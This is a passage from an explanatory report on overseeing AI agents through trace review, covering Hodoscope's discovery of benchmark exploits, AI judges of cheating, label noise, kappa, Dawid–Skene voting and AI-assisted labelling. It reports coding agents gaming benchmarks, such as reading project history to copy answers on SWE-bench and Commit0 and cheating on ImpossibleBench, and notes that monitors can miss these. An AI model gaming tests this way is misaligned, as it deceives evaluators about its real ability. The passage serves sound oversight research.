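| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weights at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker AI models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached the first marked action 6 to 23 times sooner than random order did. The gain was smallest on Commit0, where the rule marked 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions, so a random search would soon find one. It was largest on ImpossibleBench, where the rule marked 1.1%.

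Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where results without the comparison varied greatly from run to run. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where Hodoscope without them did no better than random order. Choosing actions only for their distance from one another did worse than random order on all three benchmarks, similar to CoreSet's results in the text classification tests. Using weaker AI models to write the summaries made little difference, so an overseer could probably save money on them. The full pipeline cost about $35 for the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench test.

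To test HDBSCAN, Zhong and colleagues clustered the comparison groups' actions and ranked the remaining group's actions by how badly they fitted those clusters. They gave HDBSCAN an advantage by using the marked answers to choose the best cluster size, but it still did worse than Hodoscope everywhere and worse than random order on SWE-bench. They explain that this use of HDBSCAN finds actions that look unlike those of other groups, but can't distinguish an isolated oddity from a habit that one group repeats.

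Hodoscope is better at revealing a pattern than at collecting every example of it, because its ranking rule moves on to other parts of the map after each choice. The first 20 actions on its list included an average of 5.6 marked actions on Commit0, but only 1.2 and 1.3 on the other two benchmarks.

These figures also measure only when a problem reaches the reviewer, who may not recognise it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the SWE-bench actions in which an agent looked through the project's history, and the model called the action "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they described the known exploit. A human expert who saw only that action might well make the same mistake.

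Zhong and colleagues examined the maps themselves, without independent reviewers, spending less than ten minutes and inspecting at most 12 actions for each discovery. Two of the researchers had helped to create ImpossibleBench, and the problems on that benchmark and SWE-bench were already known. The Commit0 discovery is stronger evidence because the flaw was previously unknown. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the old history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

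Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare. It won't reveal a behaviour that is equally common in all of them, and a behaviour that occurs in a single session may not form a visible patch on the map. A platform could use each unfamiliar cluster as one group and labelled traces of the nearest known type as the other. The map would then show which actions distinguish the cluster from that type. Even a type with four flagged traces might be visible, since four sessions of 50 actions each would give 200 points. This use is untested. All three benchmarks involved coding, so the summary instructions would need changing for agents that shop or book flights.

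### Searching for a behaviour already in mind

Zhong and colleagues contrast Hodoscope with two other tools for reviewing traces, both of which require the reviewer to have a behaviour in mind. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, turns a plain-language question into precise criteria, searches for matching behaviour and counts how often it occurs. Inspect Scout, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses language models and text patterns to scan for chosen problems, such as a badly configured test or an agent's awareness that it is being tested.

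They would therefore be more useful after an expert has described a new type. The platform could then search all of the month's traces for the behaviour described, including the 8,790 that the novelty detector didn't flag.

Examples from Hodoscope can also go into the instructions for an AI model that judges whole traces. Zhong and colleagues spent less than ten minutes choosing six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench and added them, with comments, to instructions that already told the judge to look for cheating. The table shows each judge's AUROC for separating traces with cheating from those without.

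| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples helped the two weakest judges and harmed the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest traces, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have led it to focus on a few patterns. They tried only one set, so other examples might not have had this effect. Before adding an expert's examples to a judge's instructions, an overseer should test the judge with and without them on traces with known labels.

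### Time and accuracy with MorphoCluster

The plankton study has the most detailed record of people labelling by cluster. MorphoCluster sorted 1,179,619 images into its 280 categories with 70.9 hours of human work, or about 16,600 images an hour. Checking and extending the clusters took 58.7 hours, an average of about three minutes for each of the 1,192 clusters. Merging, arranging and naming them took the other 12.2 hours.

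Most of the speed came from extending clusters. After a reviewer approves a small, pure cluster, MorphoCluster lists the unassigned images in order of similarity to it, in pages of 50. The reviewer checks pages further and further down the list until the images stop matching, then finds the boundary by binary search. All images before the boundary join the cluster, including many that nobody has looked at. In a slower mode, the reviewer can judge images near the boundary one at a time.

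If 30 candidate traces are sorted by similarity, an expert could find the cluster's boundary by repeatedly halving the list. This would take about five readings, or an hour instead of six. It works only if every trace before the boundary belongs to the cluster. If some traces rank highly because they share a task, the expert will include traces of other agents without reading them. The five traces the expert reads also aren't a random sample, so the expert can't use them to estimate the purity of the extended cluster.

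To measure accuracy, one of the researchers reviewed random samples from each category and removed the images that didn't belong. On average, 95% of the images in a category were correct, compared with 74% in an earlier expert labelling with 65 classes. But the same researcher had also done the sorting in MorphoCluster and much of the earlier labelling, so Schröder and colleagues describe the figures as a measure of self-consistency. The older classes also grouped organisms by biology, which can put images that look very different in the same class.

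The comparison of speed is weaker still. Schröder and colleagues say that people can label between about 300 and 15,000 images an hour with EcoTaxa, a tool that predicts a label for each image for people to check. That range comes from personal communication and covers projects of different size and difficulty. They did not test the same people sorting the same images with both tools.

To test how the method handles new classes, Schröder and colleagues left four known classes out when they trained the network that produced the embeddings. Each became the most common class in at least one cluster. The smallest of these classes appeared only in the last round, because the software looks for large clusters first. About 16,400 images, or 1.4%, never joined any cluster, and some small or varied classes from the earlier labelling disappeared.

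They expect the method to work best with at least 100 objects per class. Only one of the five new types in the invented example has that many traces. A person can judge a page of plankton images at a glance, but 50 traces would take ten hours to read, so the figure of three minutes per cluster can't be used to estimate how long it would take to review a cluster of agent traces.

### When a neat summary hides a mixed cluster

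A written summary can make a mixed cluster look uniform. In the cluster with 24 traces of a familiar product and six of a new agent, three random traces will all come from the familiar product about half the time. If a model summarises those three and the expert sees the same three as examples, they will match the summary and give the expert no reason to suspect a mixture. If the expert reads three other random traces instead, the chance that the new agent appears in neither set falls to 23%.

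Summaries can also hide differences by being too general. Hodoscope's instructions are designed to produce similar summaries for similar actions, and this improved its results. But one agent might read a project's history to understand a fault while another reads it to copy the answer, and both actions could get the same two-line summary. The expert would have to read the surrounding raw actions to tell them apart.

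It isn't clear how often this would mislead experts. Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's cluster titles, but few members of those clusters were out of place, so we can infer little from the checks about badly mixed clusters. Nobody appears to have compared reviewers' decisions on the same mixed clusters of agent traces with and without a summary.

In their earlier work with EcoTaxa, Schröder and colleagues noticed that they often accepted its predictions for categories that interested them less when they were short of time. They think this is less of a problem when a reviewer only has to decide whether a cluster is uniform, though they didn't measure it. An overseer could reduce the risk by asking whether the cluster is uniform before showing a suggested name or summary. Counts made by a script, such as "27 of 30 sessions pasted text into forms", would also help, because the expert can see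 that there are exceptions and open those three sessions.

An intruder test could show whether the summaries leave out something important. The expert sees five traces from one cluster and one from a neighbouring cluster, in random order, and picks the one that doesn't belong. All six should involve the same task, or the intruder will be too easy to spot. A guess will be right one time in six, and three guesses in a row will all be right one time in 216. If experts can find the intruder from the raw traces but not from the summaries, the summaries are missing whatever sets the cluster apart. Reading six full traces takes 72 minutes, so the platform could run this test on only a few clusters, preferably before its experts start relying on the summaries for the rest.

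## How often are expert labels wrong, and how many opinions does a case need?

In the invented example so far, an expert who reads a trace always labels it correctly. Real experts make errors and contradict one another, and the resulting faults in the labels are called label noise. The usual remedy is a second opinion, but that takes another 12 minutes of reading and helps with only some kinds of error.

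The evidence for this step is more direct than for the earlier ones, because several teams have had people annotate agent traces. But the teams mostly asked annotators whether or why an agent failed, not what type of agent it was. The rest of the evidence comes from email security, photographs and malware.

### Four causes of a wrong label

| Cause | Example | Does another opinion help? | What else helps |
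|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The expert overlooks one odd action in a long trace | Usually | Pointing the reader to the relevant steps |
| Missing evidence | The site's records don't show what distinguishes two products | Only if the second reader knows more | Better records, or the label "cannot tell" |
| Vague category | Nobody has decided whether a familiar product with a new model is a new type | It reveals the problem but can't settle it | A clearer definition |
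| Real disagreement | One expert thinks autonomy matters most, another thinks purpose does | No | A decision by whoever will use the labels |

Experts make mistakes even in simple judgements. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports an example from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), in which experts judged whether web agents completed their tasks. One task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot. The agent opened an item with a mobile screenshot, but the trace was labelled a success.

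Missing evidence is harder to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked experts to find the mistake that made a team of agents fail. When an agent had searched the web without success, the experts had to visit the sites themselves to learn whether the information was absent or the agent had missed it. A platform's experts can't always do this, because a page may have changed since the session.

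In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), reviewers agreed poorly at first, largely because the categories were vague. Some cases were borderline, and reviewers interpreted finely divided failure types differently. Asking annotators to describe each trace before they see the labels can reveal such problems early. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) did this with 200 failed traces, each read by three annotators, and then checked how well its categories covered their descriptions. An overseer could use the same method to find traces that fit no existing type.

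### Cohen's kappa

Two experts can agree often just because one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the share of cases on which they agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*).

Suppose two experts sort the same 100 flagged traces into "known" and "new", and each calls 20 of them new. They both say "new" for 12 traces and "known" for 72, so they agree on 84%. If each had picked 20 traces at random, they would both say "new" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "known" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

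When Huang and colleagues tested their annotation workbench, two AI models agreed on 91% of labels, with a kappa of 0.82. Those figures imply that the models would agree on 50% of labels by chance. With the 80–20 split in the example above, 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, but one can be calculated from the other if experts make errors independently. If two labels are equally common and each expert is right with probability *a*, the expected kappa is (2*a* − 1)². This gives a kappa of 0.36 for experts who are right 80% of the time and 0.81 for experts who are right 95% of the time.

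### How well people agree about agent traces

The annotators in these studies had different tasks. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had them mark every error in a trace. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classifies the failures of research agents, *CodeTracer* (2026) looks for the critical wrong step in coding sessions, and *Failure as a Process* (2026) records when a coding agent's errors began and how they developed.

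| Source | Annotators | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 6 | 1,302 traces, some labelled twice | 89.3% agreement on success |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 4 | 148 traces, 63 of them reviewed | Reviewers changed about 5% of steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 184 failures | Annotators unsure of 15–30% of their labels |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | 3 | 50 traces | κ = 0.85 in the last of five rounds |
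| *CodeTracer* | 2 per trace | Random 15% of its traces | κ = 0.73 |
| *Failure as a Process* | 2 per trace | 1,184 failed traces | κ = 0.78–0.94 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | 2 | 280 failures, steps and published records | κ = 0.61–0.79 |

Reading took much longer than the 12 minutes in the invented example. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators needed 30 minutes for a trace of web research and 40 for one of software repair. Four rounds of checking, at about 20 minutes each, brought the totals to 110 and 120 minutes. Zhang and colleagues' three experts took 84.3 hours to go through 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. Finding an exact mistake is probably slower than recognising a type of agent, but if each reading took 30 minutes, the platform's 40 hours would allow only 80 readings.

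Several of the agreement figures are less reassuring than they look. The 5% in *TRAIL* is the share of existing labels that reviewers changed, and people may leave a doubtful label in place even if they wouldn't have chosen it. About 71% of the steps had no marked error, and reviewers presumably agreed on those easily. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found problems that remained after the review. Annotators had placed related errors sometimes in the tool's step and sometimes in the model's, and some of their written reasons contradicted the text they had marked.

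In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each trace and made the final decisions independently. Both started from the same draft, so an error in it could have misled both and still counted as agreement. The 0.85 in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* came after four earlier rounds, and a new expert with only the written definitions might not do as well.

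*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports a re-check of Lù and colleagues' labels that gives reason not to treat agreement as accuracy. An expert reviewed 30 traces, drawn at random from the best of those labelled successful, and judged that eight (27%) had failed. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%, and this expert may also have been wrong about some of the traces.

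At the low end of agreement, four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two people) of 0.398 when they judged whether cooperating agents had properly grounded what they told each other. One such fault is stating a count without confirming it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* reported a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 for its first attempts. Its later, higher figures came from a second annotator who had practised on separate examples and couldn't see the earlier labels.

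These low values are close to the 0.36 expected from independent experts who are right 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes two equally common labels, but 80% seems a reasonable guess for experts using categories they haven't yet practised.

### One opinion or several

Suppose the question has two possible answers, each expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. A majority of five is right with probability 94.2%. The table shows what 200 readings would yield.

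| Opinions per trace | Label is right | Traces labelled | Expected wrong labels | Traces labelled if reading stops early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 66 | 7 | 86 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 40 | 2 | 55 |

The last column assumes that labelling stops as soon as the remaining experts can't change the result. Two experts agree on 68% of traces, so a third has to read only the other 32%. This lowers the average from 3 readings per trace to 2.32, with no loss of accuracy.

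Getting one opinion per trace produces about 160 correct labels, far more than the other options, but also 40 wrong ones that nobody can identify. For discovering new types, the extra traces are more useful than second opinions. If the platform will block an account because of a label, it should get a second opinion.

Asking more experts also helps less on hard questions. If experts are right only 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of five 68.3%. If a misleading feature makes them right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, so asking more experts makes the label more likely to be wrong.

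A label for a whole cluster should be based on more opinions than a label for one trace. Suppose the 120 flagged traces of the platform's largest new type form one pure cluster, and each expert reads three of them before giving a verdict. A single verdict has a 20% chance of mislabelling all 120, so the expected number of wrong labels is 24. A majority of three reduces this to about 12.5. The two extra verdicts take six readings and correct 11.5 labels on average, whereas six readings of unrelated traces would produce 4.8 correct labels. By this count, extra opinions are a better use of expert time for any cluster of more than about 50 traces. If a wrong label does more harm than a missing one, they are worthwhile for smaller clusters too.

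The platform can get some second opinions without adding any readings. Its experts planned to read seven more traces from each of eight promising clusters, and someone who did not take part in the first pass could read those instead. If the two experts give different answers, the cluster may be mixed or one of the experts may be wrong. Having the second expert also reread one of the first three traces from each cluster would help show which. That would add eight readings, which would have to come from the 24 set aside for searching near the rarest type.

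### When experts make the same mistake

Suppose all experts give the same wrong label to one trace in ten, perhaps because a new agent behaves like a familiar product. On the other nine, each expert is right eight times out of nine, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. But a majority of three is now right only 86.9% of the time and a majority of five 89.0%, and adding more experts can't raise this above 90%.

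Experts are likely to make the same errors if they trained together, read the same misleading summary or see the same incomplete records. The second expert should therefore see the raw trace before any summary or earlier verdict and, if possible, have a different background or access to different evidence. AI labellers can make the same errors as each other too.

### More cases or better raters?

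Two studies offer evidence on how to divide a budget between more cases and more raters, although neither varied only that. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2023), ten analysts at a financial company judged whether employees' emails might be leaking confidential data. For privacy reasons, they saw subject lines, file names and sender details, but not the message or its attachments. Another team with full access supplied the correct answers.

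In the first of two experiments, three analysts each trained their own classifier, two trained one each and swapped halfway, and five labelled the same emails to train one classifier together. Each analyst labelled 20 emails in each of eight rounds. Each of the group's labels took five readings, but its classifier did worse than the individuals' classifiers. Agreement within the group also tended to fall over time, which Chung and colleagues link to the lack of feedback and discussion.

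The voting rule may explain part of this result. The group labelled an email "anomalous" if at least two of the five analysts did, which is less than a majority. If each analyst is independently right 80% of the time, this rule would wrongly flag 26% of harmless emails, compared with 20% for one analyst and 6% for a majority vote. The experiment shows that using a group can waste a lot of reading time, but because of the voting rule, it doesn't show that five opinions are worse than one.

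In the second experiment, Chung and colleagues divided ten analysts into a better and a weaker group by the performance of the classifiers they had trained. The better analysts gave more correct labels but reported less confidence. Higher confidence tended to go with more correct labels in the better group and with fewer in the weaker group. This difference was only borderline significant. Because the researchers divided the analysts after seeing the results, and there were so few of them, this is weak evidence for a general rule.

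A weak annotator can be confident, which is a good reason not to weight votes by confidence without checking it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the experts first discussed the labels they had marked as uncertain. A weak but confident annotator would mark few, so that step alone would miss many of the worst labels. Each expert also reviewed another's work, which gave a second chance to catch them. A platform could test its experts on a few traces whose types it already knows, and compare their confidence with their results.

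Experts' confidence can help in choosing cases to label if they judge it well. Chung and colleagues tried a selection rule that favoured emails similar to those analysts had felt sure about, while still looking for cases that were difficult for the classifier. The resulting classifier's F1 was around 10% higher than with a rule that ignored confidence. Analysts were also more confident in their labels under this rule, most clearly in the early rounds, before the remaining cases became hard for everyone.

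*Agile Modeling*, by Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, compared labels from the person who defines a category with labels from a crowd. Fourteen volunteers each took a visual concept, such as "gourmet tuna" or "stop sign", decided what it covered and rated 600 images. For "stop sign", the volunteer counted only real traffic signs, not drawings or stickers. Crowd workers rated either 600 or 3,000 images, using instructions the volunteers had written after seeing difficult cases. For the seven concepts that an existing model handled worst, classifiers trained on the volunteers' 600 ratings beat those trained on the crowd's 3,000.

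The volunteers had an advantage because their own ratings also served as the test. A crowd that understood "gourmet" differently would score lower even if its definition was just as sensible. But an overseer is in the same position as the volunteers, because the labels have to serve the overseer's purpose. When people disagree about what the category means, an hour with the person who will act on the labels may be more useful than several extra hours of reading by people who have to guess what that person wants.

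### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives every expert equal weight. The Dawid–Skene method instead estimates what kinds of mistake each labeller makes and takes them into account. It works in four steps:

1. Give each trace provisional probabilities from the votes. If two of three experts say "new", the trace starts as 67% new.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct for the moment. Use them to estimate how common each type is and to draw up an error table for each expert, showing how often that expert gives each label to traces of each type.
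3. Recalculate the probabilities for every trace. The score for a type is its overall share multiplied by each expert's chance of giving the answer they gave if the trace belonged to that type. Divide each score by the total so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

For example, suppose 20% of traces are new. Expert A labels 90% of new traces and 2% of known traces "new". Experts B and C each label 60% of new traces and 20% of known traces "new". On one trace, A says "new" while B and C say "known". The score for "new" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288, and the score for "known" is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0102. The trace is therefore 74% likely to be new, although two of the three experts labelled it "known". An overseer could send traces with a probability near 50% to another expert.

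Experts' error rates can be estimated from how often they agree with each other, even when no correct answers are available. Suppose there are two equally common types, and each expert errs independently of the others and is equally accurate on both types. If A and B are right with probabilities *a* and *b* and agree at rate *r*, then 2*r* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). With three experts, the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For example, if A agrees with B on 74% of traces, A with C on 74%, and B with C on 68%, the values of 2*r* − 1 are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36, so (2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 0.36 = 0.64. A is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for B and C.

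The method fails with only two experts, because their agreement gives a single equation, which isn't enough to tell which of them is better. With three experts, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 20% would produce exactly the same agreement as 90%, 80% and 80%, so the method has to assume that experts do better than guessing.

Shared errors distort the estimates most. Suppose B and C are still right 80% of the time but often make the same mistakes, so that they agree on 90% of traces. The same equations now put accuracy at about 95% for B and C and 77% for A. The method would give more weight to the two weaker experts than to the best one because they agree with each other.

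The platform would also have too little data. With six possible labels (the five new types and "known"), each expert's table has 36 cells. Three experts reading the same 66 traces would provide 198 answers to fill 108 cells, and most of those answers would concern known agents. Estimating a single accuracy for each expert would be safer, and a few traces whose types are already known would help check the estimates. The method also can't propose a type that isn't on the list.

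### What malware names show about voting

Malware analysts have long combined opinions in this way, by counting the votes of antivirus products. In *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) cite an average of about ten hours for a person to fully analyse an unfamiliar program. They collected 3,095 malicious programs from 454 families, with labels from detailed expert reports by 14 security organisations. The majority vote of antivirus products gave the right family 62.1% of the time. AVClass, a popular tool that cleans up the names the products assign before counting votes, was right 46.8% of the time.

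Independent voters should have done much better. If 25 products were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. In practice, products may give no family name, copy one another or use different names for the same family.

Extra votes don't remove the label noise caused by aliases, which are different names for the same type. If three experts call the same new agent "form-paster", "fast shopper" and "unknown agent 4", a vote treats them as disagreeing even though they agree. Merging the names requires deciding where one type ends and another begins. Joyce and colleagues found the line between an alias and a variant unclear, so they counted a family as a variant if its makers had added significant functions and later reports used a new name, and as an alias if it had only been rebranded. An overseer needs a similar rule for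 an agent that changes its name, model or harness.

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) deals with aliases and shared errors before combining the votes. It treats two differently spelled family names as one if both occur in more than 1,000 reports and each appears in more than 95% of the reports that contain the other. Requiring the 95% overlap in both directions prevents a rare name from being merged into a common one just because they often appear together. Products that share an owner or a detection engine count as one vote when they give the same name.

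ClarAVy then applies a faster approximation of Dawid–Skene, because the ordinary version would have needed more than a terabyte of memory to store the error tables for 103 products and about 50,000 families. The tool was 8 percentage points more accurate than the previous leading one on the *MOTIF* programs and 12 points more accurate on another collection. It labelled nearly 40 million files, far more than a platform with 200 readings would handle, but merging names and grouping related voters don't need that much data.

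ClarAVy also stops treating a name as a family when fewer than three unrelated products use it, unless the name is an alias of another. This rule removes many false names from a huge archive, but it would be harmful for an overseer to copy it, because only one expert may recognise a new type of agent at first. The overseer should keep that expert's label as provisional and ask a second expert to read the same trace.

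## How much of the labelling can AI models do?

An AI labeller is an AI model that assigns labels instead of an expert or before an expert does. In the invented example, it could read all 10,000 of the platform's traces, which would take the experts 2,000 hours. The overseer would then have to decide how the experts should use their 40 hours.

| Arrangement | What the experts do | What the overseer gets | Main weakness |
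|---|---|---|---|
| The model labels first | Correct its labels | A checked label for every trace they read | Experts may accept wrong suggestions |
| The model labels what it is sure of | Label the rest | A limit on the total share of wrong labels | Confident errors mostly go unread |
| The model labels everything | Read an audit sample | Corrected totals | Individual labels stay wrong |

An audit sample is a random set of traces that experts read to measure the errors in the other labels.

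Researchers have tested AI models on agent traces, but mostly asked them whether an agent succeeded or broke a rule, rather than what type of agent it was. Most of the evidence on people who accept a model's suggestions comes from medicine and news. Tests of the statistical methods below used texts, photographs, surveys and proteins.

### How well AI models judge agent traces

AI judges do best on narrow questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, an AI judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 traces, with a kappa of 0.89. On whole traces, *iOSWorld* (2026) reports a kappa of at least 0.64 between its judge and each of four annotators. Larger judges did no better, and one, GPT-5.4, rejected too many traces that people had passed.

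*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar difference with coding agents. AI judges agreed strongly with people on local checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which meant keeping track of every action in a long log. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that a judge of computer-use agents may have to consider how an agent reached its result over hundreds of steps, as well as the result. Recognising a type by its behaviour is this harder kind of task. An overseer may therefore do better to ask an AI labeller several narrow questions, such as whether the agent pasted text into forms, and work out the type from the answers.

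People disagree about whole traces too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether phone agents had succeeded, and pairs who read the same trace agreed 88.4% of the time on average. The four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* agreed poorly with one another about grounding, but an AI judge agreed well with their majority (kappa 0.707). A fifth expert might have matched the majority just as well, so this doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert.

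AI labels are more reliable when averaged than individually. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with two experts' scores for agents that plan experiments. On one skill, the judge's rank correlations with the two experts were 0.86 and 0.92 for models' average scores, but only 0.59 and 0.72 for single traces. The experts' correlation with each other on single traces was 0.65. Averaging reduces random errors but not a constant bias, and rank correlation can't reveal such a bias because adding, say, three points to every score doesn't change the ranking.

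### When experts correct the model's labels

Correcting a suggested label is faster than labelling from scratch, but some of the time saved may come from not checking the suggestion. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Because the product was fictitious, the experiment doesn't show how often a real system would mislead radiologists.

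Experts may be even more likely to accept wrong labels for agent traces, because they can accept a label in a second but need 12 minutes to read a trace. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer more to a model when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this.

Asking experts how confident they are won't show which of them a model has misled. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles before and after seeing a GPT model's label and explanation. Their agreement with the reference labels rose from 68% to 76% when the model's label fully matched the reference, and fell from 26% to 18% when it fully diverged. Their confidence rose by almost the same amount in both cases.

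Some people defer less to the model. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), researchers changed about 16% of their labels after seeing the model's, and still disagreed with it on about half. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with more negative views of AI were more accurate overall, although they also changed more labels that were already right.

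In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own, and those labels sometimes helped them notice cases they had overlooked. This precaution improves the labels but saves no expert time. The overseer should keep the expert's answers from both before and after seeing the model's label, because people in the news study also classified each article first and still moved towards wrong labels.

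Measuring whether suggestions help is also hard, because the result depends on whose labels count as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students classified 50 knee X-rays with and without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. Measured against the labels in the public collection that had also supplied the classifier's training data, its help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of radiology readers then judged 23 of the images too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily have been chance. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) raises the related concern that a model will look better than it is if experts' labels follow its suggestions and the overseer then uses those labels to grade it.

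Specialists may gain little from a model's suggestions on rare cases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

Using a second model as the checker can fail in the same way. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) gave language models neutral instructions to look for wrong product labels, and the models found none of the errors. With instructions to be sceptical, the final version reached an F1 of 0.99, but that score isn't a fair measure because the system received the true labels as part of its input.

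### Planted errors

A better model can make careful checking harder to sustain. If the model mislabels a share *p* of traces and the expert catches a share *q* of those errors, the final labels are right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*). When *p* is 10%, an expert who catches 80% of the errors produces labels that are 98% accurate, and one who accepts every label produces labels that are 90% accurate. When *p* is 1%, the figures are 99.8% and 99%, so the overseer can hardly tell the two experts apart by their results.

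Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study what this does to pay. In one of their simple cases, a worker who makes an effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches a share *e* of the errors, at a personal cost of *e*² ÷ 2. If the worker earns *R* for each correct label, the expected gain is

*R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*² ÷ 2,

which is highest when *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.8, the overseer has to pay 8 units per correct label when *p* is 10%, but 80 units when *p* is 1%. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit as the model's errors disappear. This includes random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with colleagues.

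Their remedy is to plant errors: with probability *ρ*, the overseer replaces the model's label with one known to be wrong, and pays the worker a bonus *b* for correcting it. The worker's best level of effort is now *ρb*, however accurate the model is. With one planted error in ten traces and a bonus of 8, the effort is 0.8 and the bonuses cost an average of 0.64 units per trace (0.1 × 8 × 0.8).

The overseer can plant an error by altering a correct label or by reusing a real mistake that somebody has since corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as plants, but there may not be many. In tests, the full method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on survey data and 70% less on protein data for an equally precise estimate. However, the researchers simulated the workers' effort, so the tests don't show how real experts would respond.

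Even if its experts are salaried, the platform could plant errors to measure how attentive they are. Planting 20 errors among their 200 readings would use four hours of their time. If they caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Ideally, the planted errors would include traces of last month's new types that the model had given familiar labels, since the platform most needs its experts to catch that kind of error.

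### When the model labels only what it is sure of

An overseer could accept every label that a model gives with at least 90% confidence, but the resulting error rate would be unpredictable. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a way to choose the cut-off so that the total error stays below a chosen limit:

1. The model labels every trace and gives each label an uncertainty score.
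2. Experts label a random sample.
3. For each possible cut-off, the sample provides an estimate of the share of all traces that fall at or below it and have a wrong label. The overseer calculates an upper confidence limit for that share.
4. The cut-off is the lowest uncertainty score at which the upper limit exceeds the permitted error.
5. Experts label every trace at or above the cut-off. The model's labels stand for the rest.

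Let *Yᵢ* be the expert label for trace *i*, *Ỹᵢ* the label it finally receives, *n* the number of traces, *ε* the permitted error and *α* the permitted chance of failure. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *α*,

(number of traces with *Ỹᵢ* ≠ *Yᵢ*) ÷ *n* ≤ *ε*.

The proof relies on the fact that accepting more of the model's labels can never reduce the number of wrong ones, so there is one point at which the true error first exceeds *ε*. The method fails only if it sets the cut-off beyond that point, which can happen only if the upper limit on the error there is too low. A 95% limit is too low at most 5% of the time, so the overseer can try many cut-offs without needing a stricter limit.

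The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its uncertainty scores are poor, though poor scores mean more work for the experts. It requires a random sample in which each trace's chance of selection is known, and it covers only the traces already in the collection, not future ones. It also assumes the expert labels are correct. If the experts are right 80% of the time, a 5% error limit only limits how often the labels disagree with the experts, and the true error rate could be much higher.

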